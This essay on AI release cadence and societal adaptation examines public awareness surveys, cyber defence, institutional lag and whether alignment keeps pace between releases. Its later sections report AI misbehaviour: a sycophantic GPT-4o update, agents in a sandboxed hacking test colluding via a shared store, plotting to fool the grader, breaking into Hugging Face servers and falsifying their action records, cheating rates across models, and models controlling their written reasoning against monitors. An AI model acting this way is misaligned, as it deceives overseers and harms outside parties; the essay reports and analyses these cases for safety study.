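Patel's rule would give the public 90 days with a model before that model could help build the next one. This delay helps only if people use it to adapt. Iterative deployment also assumes that people adapt between releases, which can be tested. If they do, people surveyed should know roughly what current models can do, institutions should update their rules before they go out of date, and defenders should fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

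### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has access to it, so withholding a model doesn't count. A company can adapt to spear phishing, in which a criminal sends personalised emails to trick staff into giving access to its systems, in three ways. It can hide employees' contact details to make the attack harder to attempt, train employees to make it less likely to succeed, and limit the damage if it does succeed, for example by keeping false documents on its servers so that the thief doesn't know which ones to trust.

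Society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. With smoking, this took decades after people widely understood the danger. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it leaves more time for these steps.

Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, calls the time available to adapt an "adaptation buffer", which runs from a capability's first appearance in a frontier model to the date when almost anyone can get it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that this gap always closes eventually, because once one company has reached a level of performance, copying it quickly gets cheaper. The cost of using AI at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by about 13-fold a year over the past three years, according to research summarised in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October (Stewart, 2026).

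Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay wide access, or researchers can forecast dangerous skills earlier so that defenders start sooner. She warns that the buffer may still be too short if progress is very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that AI might speed up its own deployment, so the long delays between earlier inventions and their effects on society are a poor guide.

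Release cadence affects how much of the buffer outsiders can use to prepare. Suppose a company's internal model acquires a dangerous skill in January and a freely downloadable model matches it in August. The buffer is seven months regardless of the release schedule. If the company releases its best model every quarter, outsiders can learn of the skill by about April and have four months to prepare. If it releases once a year, in December, they learn of it from the downloadable model in August, when the buffer has ended.

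A developer can give the same warning by announcing a model without releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Releasing the model may shorten the time society has to adapt, because other developers can train their own models on its outputs.

### What people know about AI

The best evidence on awareness comes from Anthropic, which asked the American public and its own staff mostly the same questions in August 2026. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports samples of 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, weighted to match the population, and 1,334 employees. Both groups judged when AI could match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery.

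The public and staff largely agreed about the present but not about the future. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the public and 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. Stanford HAI (2026), drawing on several large surveys, also found wide gaps between what experts and the public expect AI to do to employment, the economy and healthcare.

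The agreement about the present is good news for iterative deployment, and few other findings bear directly on cadence. If companies released models only once a year, the public's picture of AI could be a year old. But the survey probably overstates the public's understanding of current AI a little, because the analysis left out the 12% to 21% of respondents, depending on the question, who answered "don't know". The scale was also coarse, with only eight tasks. Staff can often try unreleased models, and a finer scale might have shown that they rated current AI higher than the public did.

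Among people who use AI at work, 26% of the public and 59% of Anthropic's staff said that a task takes them at most a quarter as long with AI as without it.

Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026). Early access can't explain most of that lead, because the gap between internal and public access to Mythos Preview was about three and a half months, roughly a fifth of 18 months. The rest must come from how staff use models that anyone could have bought, so releasing models more often would do almost nothing to reduce it. Some of the lead is weak evidence about adaptation, though, because Anthropic gives its staff larger AI budgets and far fewer of them do manual or service work.

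Opinion can shift within weeks. The pollster repeated the public survey with 7,613 adults from 17 to 24 September, after the cluster of releases at the start of the month. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. Chance alone would rarely produce a five-point change in samples this large, but the survey asked many questions and this answer changed the most. AI was also in the news that summer for other reasons, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The economic growth implied by the median person's answers barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.6% a year.

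### How quickly people take up new models

Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 65% of American adults used a language model in the week before a May 2026 survey, up from 52% in early 2025. The increase in weekly use was probably larger, because the 52% includes everyone who said they *ever* used such models (Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, 2025). In that earlier survey, 27% used them several times a week or more and 25% used them less often. Weekly use therefore rose from between 27% and 52% to 65% in little more than a year.

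People are also using AI more often. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. None of this obviously depends on release cadence, because a person can start using ChatGPT every day without noticing which model is behind it.

Software developers keep up with new releases much more closely. Vercel, a cloud company that many web developers use, found that AI models have a half-life of six weeks and that most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models*). If the half-life means that traffic to a model halves every six weeks, only a quarter is left after twelve, so a customer that spent three months checking a model for safety would finish after most others had switched to other models.

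Vercel sells tools that make it easy to switch between models, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Its customers are also unusually quick to switch, and hospitals and banks probably switch much more slowly. The figure measures traffic, so a few heavy users can outweigh thousands of light ones.

Developers can switch to a new model without adapting to it. They can replace one model with another by changing a line of code, without learning anything about how the new one fails, and at this speed many probably do.

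### Whether defenders stay ahead

Cybersecurity is the best place to look for adaptation, because defenders had a clear warning in April. Their first response was large. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 serious software vulnerabilities disclosed by notable organisations in June 2026, around 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Organisations can fix the flaws they find, so this is evidence that people used the buffer, though Anthropic subsidised part of the effort by giving its partners free access.

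The deadline comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers can't withdraw them after release, and users can remove the safeguards. Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026) compare these models with closed ones on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Access | Cybersecurity score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | Closed | 157 |
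| GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October | Open-weight | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Closed | 162 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Closed, selected partners | 165 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (September) | Closed | 171 |

The best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, though this lag is approximate because some scores come from only a few tests. By late October, more than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, no open-weight model had matched it, so by this measure the buffer for its level of skill had not yet ended.

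For some attacks, the window for adapting had already closed. When developers publish a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't installed the fix yet. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe tests in which GLM-5.3 developed such attacks without human help. It built working attacks on six of the most recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using webpages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. It failed against Chrome, though Epoch AI thinks better prompting or a stronger model could change that. If the cost fell at the average rate for AI, the same attack would cost less than $80 a year later.

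The large number of newly discovered flaws is more dangerous than it looks. Every fix that developers publish before it reaches users gives attackers a clue to the flaw, and developers had far more fixes to publish in 2026. Adaptation requires distributing fixes as well as finding flaws, and distribution is often slower.

Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that polls by Epoch AI and the research company Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the October wave in this series covered 2,015 adults whom Ipsos recruited by postal address, a better method than letting people sign up. But polls of that size could easily miss a small change, such as a rise from 10% of adults to 11.5%.

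There is a bigger reason not to count this as successful adaptation. The comparison starts with the launch of Fable 5, which hands hacking requests to a weaker model, and the most dangerous skills hadn't spread to the public by September. We would therefore expect a flat line whether or not defenders had prepared. A fairer test will come after open-weight models pass the level of Mythos Preview.

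A figure that seemed to conflict with the polls circulated in November. The outlet 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months*, relayed a post on X attributing to "Rand Group" an estimate that annualised incidents had risen from 3,500 to almost 10,000. The post gave no method, so the estimate deserves little weight. Even if it were right, it wouldn't contradict the polls, because a survey of 2,000 adults could miss a few thousand extra incidents, mostly at companies.

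Adapting in a hurry can also cause damage. From 11 to 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, which can itself cause faults. It also reported that the US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the agency's outage, though that explanation covers only one of the outages. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that its own did not stem from AI.

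### How long institutions take

Small steps help an institution only if it can respond to them in time. The table compares typical response times with the pace of the public frontier, assuming the frontier rises 14 points a year and a new record comes every 50 days.

| Process | Time needed | Rise in the frontier | New records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government access to a model before release | Up to 30 days | 1.2 points | Less than 1 |
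| METR's autumn review of progress at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 3 points | 1 or 2 |
| A US federal agency's budget, from first plans to the start of the fiscal year | About 18 months | 21 points | About 11 |
| The European Union's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 46 points | About 24 |

Safety testing can just about keep up with the release schedule, but procurement and legislation can't. An agency that began planning in April 2025 for the fiscal year starting in October 2026 would have used o3, with a score of 147, as its example of the best public AI. By the time it could spend the money, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had reached 169. That increase amounts to more than one and a half generation-scale jumps between planning and buying, even though no single release was close to one.

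Changing the release cadence would not help this agency, because the total rise is the same however companies divide it. Only slower progress or a faster budget process would narrow the gap, so slow institutions matter to the debate over how fast AI should progress rather than how often companies should release models. Bernardi and colleagues similarly warn that AI may create problems faster than society can implement solutions, and that some of the damage may be hard to reverse. Mass unemployment, for example, could cause political instability that makes every later response harder.

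Early releases can still improve a slow process while it is under way. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the law took effect in August 2024. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, but negotiators had time to add them. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT internal until 2025, Europe might have adopted a law written mostly for an older kind of AI.

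Governments can also move very quickly when they already have the power to act, as the US Commerce Department did with Fable 5 in June.

### Model fatigue

Frequent releases burden the companies that buy AI. Zhen Lu, chief executive of the AI company Runpod, said "model fatigue" had become a real problem, according to September reporting from CNBC relayed by IT之家. Executives and IT managers have to spend time and money comparing models' prices and abilities to avoid falling behind. Suresh Vasudevan, who runs the AI company Clockwork Systems, said that testing uses up valuable computing power. His company might want to evaluate ten models for a task but test only five.

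More frequent releases can leave buyers testing a smaller share of models. A buyer that can test five models a quarter would test every model if developers released five, but only half if they divided the same progress into ten releases. Each untested model differs only slightly from one the buyer knows, which limits the risk. But a buyer that skips releases may miss one with a large change in a single skill, such as hacking.

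Statements from two chief executives are weak evidence, and both work in an industry where people have strong opinions about their suppliers. Nobody quoted in the piece measured how much companies test or whether they now test less.

### Whether small steps teach people or dull their attention

Optimists think people learn about AI through constant contact with it. The pessimistic view is that this contact makes AI's progress harder to notice, just as parents are the last to notice how much their child has grown. Vasudevan leaned towards the pessimistic view. He said that every release is now so strong that people can hardly tell what counts as a real leap, and that they feel the change only when they look back at where they started.

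Between June and November 2026, the record score rose by nearly 12 points, close to the distance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in steps of about 3 to 5 points. According to figures in Epoch AI's newsletters, Fable 5 held the record in June with a score of about 162. Fable 5.1 reached 166 on 1 September, GPT-6 Astra reached 169 two days later, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November. A government or company that reacts only when a single release improves the record by more than, say, 6 points would not have reacted to any of them.

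Some evidence suggests that conspicuous jumps prompt more adaptation than small updates. The record number of disclosed vulnerabilities followed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced as a break with what came before, rather than one of the monthly updates. The comparison is heavily confounded, since Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking and Anthropic organised the response itself. But OpenAI's argument for small steps treats shock as mainly harmful, and in this case shocking the right few organisations seems to have helped.

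It is harder to show that the wider public has stopped paying attention. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe AI as underwhelming in daily use but terrifying in its trajectory, which would explain why familiarity reassures people more than it should. But that is a newspaper-style column, and the surveys don't suggest complacency. Anthropic's first Public Record survey (2026) found that 64% of nearly 52,000 Americans feared job losses from AI in late 2025. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 50% of respondents were not confident that most people would use AI appropriately and effectively, while 15% were.

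People can worry about AI and still underestimate its pace. The August survey fits this description, since the public knew what AI could do but expected far less from it by 2030 than Anthropic's staff did. The staff may be too optimistic, but if the public is wrong, frequent releases have taught people what AI can do now without showing them how fast it is improving.

Developers usually compare a new model with the one it replaces, but comparing it with a model from a year earlier might also be useful. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by 5 points, the largest rise since o1. It beat GPT-5 Pro, the best public model of a year earlier, by about 24 points, the same as GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.

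## Evidence on whether alignment methods keep up from one release to the next

Developers can respond to a release faster than governments because they can change the model itself. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment relies partly on this. The best-documented example of a company learning from a release is an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, flatter its users.

### The GPT-4o update

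OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It praised them too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

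OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through testing. The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was a new reinforcement learning reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no launch test for it. With only a vague complaint to weigh against good results, OpenAI released the update.

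By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking future launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

This is a success for iterative deployment, because within days users exposed a fault that testing had missed, and OpenAI changed its process. But the fault was unusually easy to deal with, since anyone could notice it in ordinary conversation and OpenAI could still go back to the old version. Developers would have much less chance to correct in time a fault that the model hides, or one that does permanent damage within an hour of release.

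The update was also the kind of release that is supposed to be safest. It had no new version number, and OpenAI didn't announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards the company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". An update that barely changes a model's score on a capability index can still change how the model behaves toward hundreds of millions of people.

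### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs far more serious behavior by OpenAI's agents during internal testing in July 2026, using about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer that was meant to have no internet access and no contact with other agents. The main model was an internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also used.

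Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these left a request for help in Artifactory, a store of software packages that the sandboxes shared. Other agents found it, and about 1,200 of them used the store as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and took it to mean that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag, so hundreds of them started working together on ways to fool the grader. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

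On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, roughly 700 agents had joined an attack on the company's servers, mainly to find clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to beat, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

The agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of which came from small trials.

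METR's team had only six days on OpenAI's premises, relied for much of the reading on AI agents that it described as often unreliable, and could not itself run the internal model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The report's broad account is still fairly reliable because it rests on messages written by the agents being studied.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of the cause to training. It describes a training run that contributed to the internal model, in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, so training strengthened it. Unauthorised communication also became more common during training, probably because OpenAI had taught its models to work in teams on other tasks.

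So the model's alignment got worse during training, before there was anything to release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported a problem with another internal model, from the same family as Astra, which found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create its own administrator login.

### Whether an earlier release could have revealed it

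The internal model was never meant for the public, so a faster release schedule would not have brought it to users. Releasing it anyway might have revealed little about this danger. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of attacks could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT adds to the model.

Users can notice misbehavior even when its rate is low. If a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs but only 0.05% of customer sessions, a company with a million agent sessions a day would still get 500 cases a day, and some customers would complain. Public use is good at exposing rare faults when each case is visible on its own. The July attack, however, required many agents with hard tasks, weak safeguards and a shared place to leave messages.

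There was also no shortage of warnings. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's own timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks Artifactory offline; rebuilding it wipes the message board |
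| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring flags unusual activity |

The people who handled the outage in early July didn't know about the message board, even though colleagues had seen activity on it more than a month earlier. OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

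Public use and outside testing had already shown that agents cheat and overreach, but teamwork on this scale was new. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. In its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had from any public model on the same set-up.

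OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published while these events were under way, called the safeguards for the launch "our most robust yet". That may well have been true of the public product, but OpenAI hadn't extended those safeguards to its own evaluations. In 2025, the company had written that if a model's risks ever became unacceptable, it would probably test the model "in secure, controlled settings" while working out how to reduce those risks. The attack came from a setting that was supposed to be secure and controlled.

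*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators for Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. People can learn only from failures they notice and survive. OpenAI was fairly lucky to do both, given that its own security alert came eight days after the break-in.

### Cheating rates from version to version

If developers learn from each release, later models should behave better on the same test. Cheating is the easiest misbehaviour to compare because several groups now measure it. A model cheats when it reaches the goal by breaking the rules of the task, for example by looking up the answer or tampering with the scorer.

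The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking exercises, and *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates for each. Gray Swan, a security company, tests a wider range of models on more ordinary tasks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The news report *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further figures from the tracker.

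| Tester | Model | Released in 2026 | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | GPT-5.4 | March | 14.1% |
| UK institute | GPT-5.5 | April | 11.4% |
| UK institute | GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 12.6% |
| UK institute | Mythos Preview | April, selected partners | 7.8% |
| UK institute | Opus 4.7 | April | 9.1% |
| Gray Swan | Opus 5 | July | 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | Opus 5.5 | September | 4.1% |
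| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 62.8% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 18.6% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Neon | November | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 0.8% |

The two testers' figures aren't comparable with each other, because the tasks are different.

OpenAI's models became more capable between March and July, but two rounds of release and feedback did not make them measurably more honest on these exercises. In 475 runs of GPT-5.4, the institute caught 67 attempts at cheating, compared with 54 for GPT-5.5 and 60 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences this small could easily be chance.

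Anthropic's record looks much better. Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5 and cheated less than a third as often. The error range for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%, but Opus 5's rate is well outside it. This is the kind of progress we would expect if OpenAI's argument is right. Opus 5.5 was also more capable in general, so a model can become more capable and cheat less at the same time. We can't tell from this comparison whether Anthropic learned anything from the public's use of Opus 5 or just improved its training in the meantime.

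Google's figures are the most erratic. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of its runs, while the Gemini 4 models that followed cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of theirs. Hydrogen and Neon came out six days apart, yet one cheated more than twice as often as the other. Capability scores for related models rarely differ by such a large factor. According to 茄子, the UK institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a model is trained, including its alignment training, as well as on its capability. That would explain why cheating can rise or fall with each release.

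A low cheating rate doesn't make a model safe in other ways. Faisal reports that the ranking reverses on indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, with Google's newest models among the strongest. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes its tracker more useful than most. But Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to the same developers, under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

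Results also depend heavily on how testers look for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier audited the same kind of test and found cheating in 0.3% of logs. Counting only successful attempts instead of all runs explains part of the gap, but not all of it.

Kouremetis then tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more often under at least one set of instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. A developer who fixed the web searches and retested only for those would think the next version had almost stopped cheating.

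### Control over written reasoning

After July, OpenAI required monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. This made sense because investigators had been able to learn what the July agents were doing by reading their reasoning. The agents had falsified records of their actions, but METR found that they didn't seem inclined to falsify their reasoning, apparently because they assumed no grader would read it.

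This remedy may be getting weaker with each release. The Chinese outlet 字母AI, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra could control its written reasoning on instruction in 60.9% of tests, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models came out less than two months apart.

The higher score could simply mean that Astra is better at following instructions in general, including instructions about how to reason. The test doesn't measure whether Astra secretly disguises its reasoning when no one has asked it to. But a monitor is easier to trust when the model couldn't fool it even if it tried, and the higher score makes that less certain for Astra.

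If the skill follows the same S-shaped curve as a benchmark, a safety property can change from mostly present to mostly absent in one release without a generation-scale jump, provided the release crosses the steep part of the curve. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 16% to 61% takes about 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's best score on the index rose by about 7 points between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra.

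Written reasoning was an imperfect guide before Astra, too. The UK institute found that reading it did not catch all the cheating in its tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that asking the models directly worked no better, because most of them would not admit to cheating.

### Whether safety training carries over

A proper experiment would train the next version of a model twice, once using what the company had learned from the current version and once without it, and compare the results. That would be very expensive at the frontier. The comparisons above between versions are a poor substitute, because the base model, the training data and the tests may all have changed at once.

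There is some evidence about how behaviour spreads from one situation to another. Faisal describes research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment. According to 字母AI, anonymous sources inside OpenAI and Anthropic say that a model's skills carry over well to new tools and tasks but that safety constraints weaken outside the situations used in training. This claim is broad, but it is consistent with what happened in July, when OpenAI's models used teamwork they had learned in approved settings where they were supposed to work alone.

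If that holds generally, developers need to repeat much of their alignment work whenever a model gains a new skill. Nearly all of the earlier work would carry over to a point update that mostly makes a model faster, but less might carry over to one that lets the model work for days instead of hours.

### When users' approval becomes a training signal

Releasing a model can also change the next one more directly. If a company trains on the answers that users liked, users' approval works as a reward, whether or not the company thinks of it that way.

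Suppose users approve of flattering answers 55% of the time and candid ones 50% of the time, and each version learns to reproduce the mix of approved answers from the one before. The odds of a flattering answer then grow by a factor of 1.1 with each version. If half the answers are flattering at the start, the share rises to about 55% after two versions and 72% after ten, although each update adds less than 2.5 percentage points.

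The GPT-4o update is the clearest public case of training on user feedback going wrong, though it involved only one round and OpenAI combined it with other changes. A company can also select for what users prefer without training on their feedback, by testing several candidates and releasing the one they like best.

More frequent releases allow more rounds of training on user feedback each year, so a small bias could build up sooner. But the effect depends on how a company uses the feedback. OpenAI's main reward signal had limited flattery for a long time before the April update. Training on feedback can also teach a model good habits, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

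### Testing time and time to learn

It is hard to say whether testing periods have become shorter, because companies seldom publish how long testing takes, and the time between training and release includes other work. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days before the wide release, and OpenAI said it would keep testing during the limited preview in between. GPT-6 Astra's delay allowed further tests. If anything, the most capable models of late 2026 seem to have had more testing time.

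Extra days of testing don't help much if the model cheats on the test. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

A company also needs time to apply what it learns from a release. Suppose a new version takes 90 days to build and test. If the company releases one every 90 days, it can fix a fault that users find at launch in the next version. If it releases one every 30 days, the next two versions are already under way when users find the fault, and the third is the first that can have the fix built in from the start. The company may be able to patch the other two, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's instructions. A built-in fix takes 90 days at either pace, so frequent releases don't slow learning, but a company working on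 several versions at once can't always use what it learns from one release to make the next one safer.

### Better models to study

The strongest counterargument is that alignment researchers have never had such good models to study. Amodei wrote in his September essay that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thought that working on the alignment of powerful AI in 2023 was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way.

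The July incident supports this, because OpenAI learned two lessons from it that nobody could have learned from GPT-4. Researchers could read the agents' reasoning and see why some joined in and others refused. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from 198 that none of its models had ever solved, so it began rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It also started training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

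Amodei was arguing for slowing down, though, and a company gains access to the gold mine when it trains a strong model, whether or not it releases the model. Releases contribute in a different way, by letting people outside the company check its claims about alignment. These people find things that the company has missed or would rather not publicise. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models and Kouremetis tested 22, and neither needed an invitation to a company's offices. METR did get an invitation but still couldn't experiment on the model that led the attack.

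A fast cadence gives these researchers more versions to compare but less time with each before it is replaced. This matters more when behaviour changes quickly. A four-month study of cheating in GPT-5.4 would have finished a few days before GPT-5.6 reached the public, and its findings would probably still have applied. If the study had been of Opus 5, it would have finished two months after Anthropic replaced that model with one that cheated less than a third as often.
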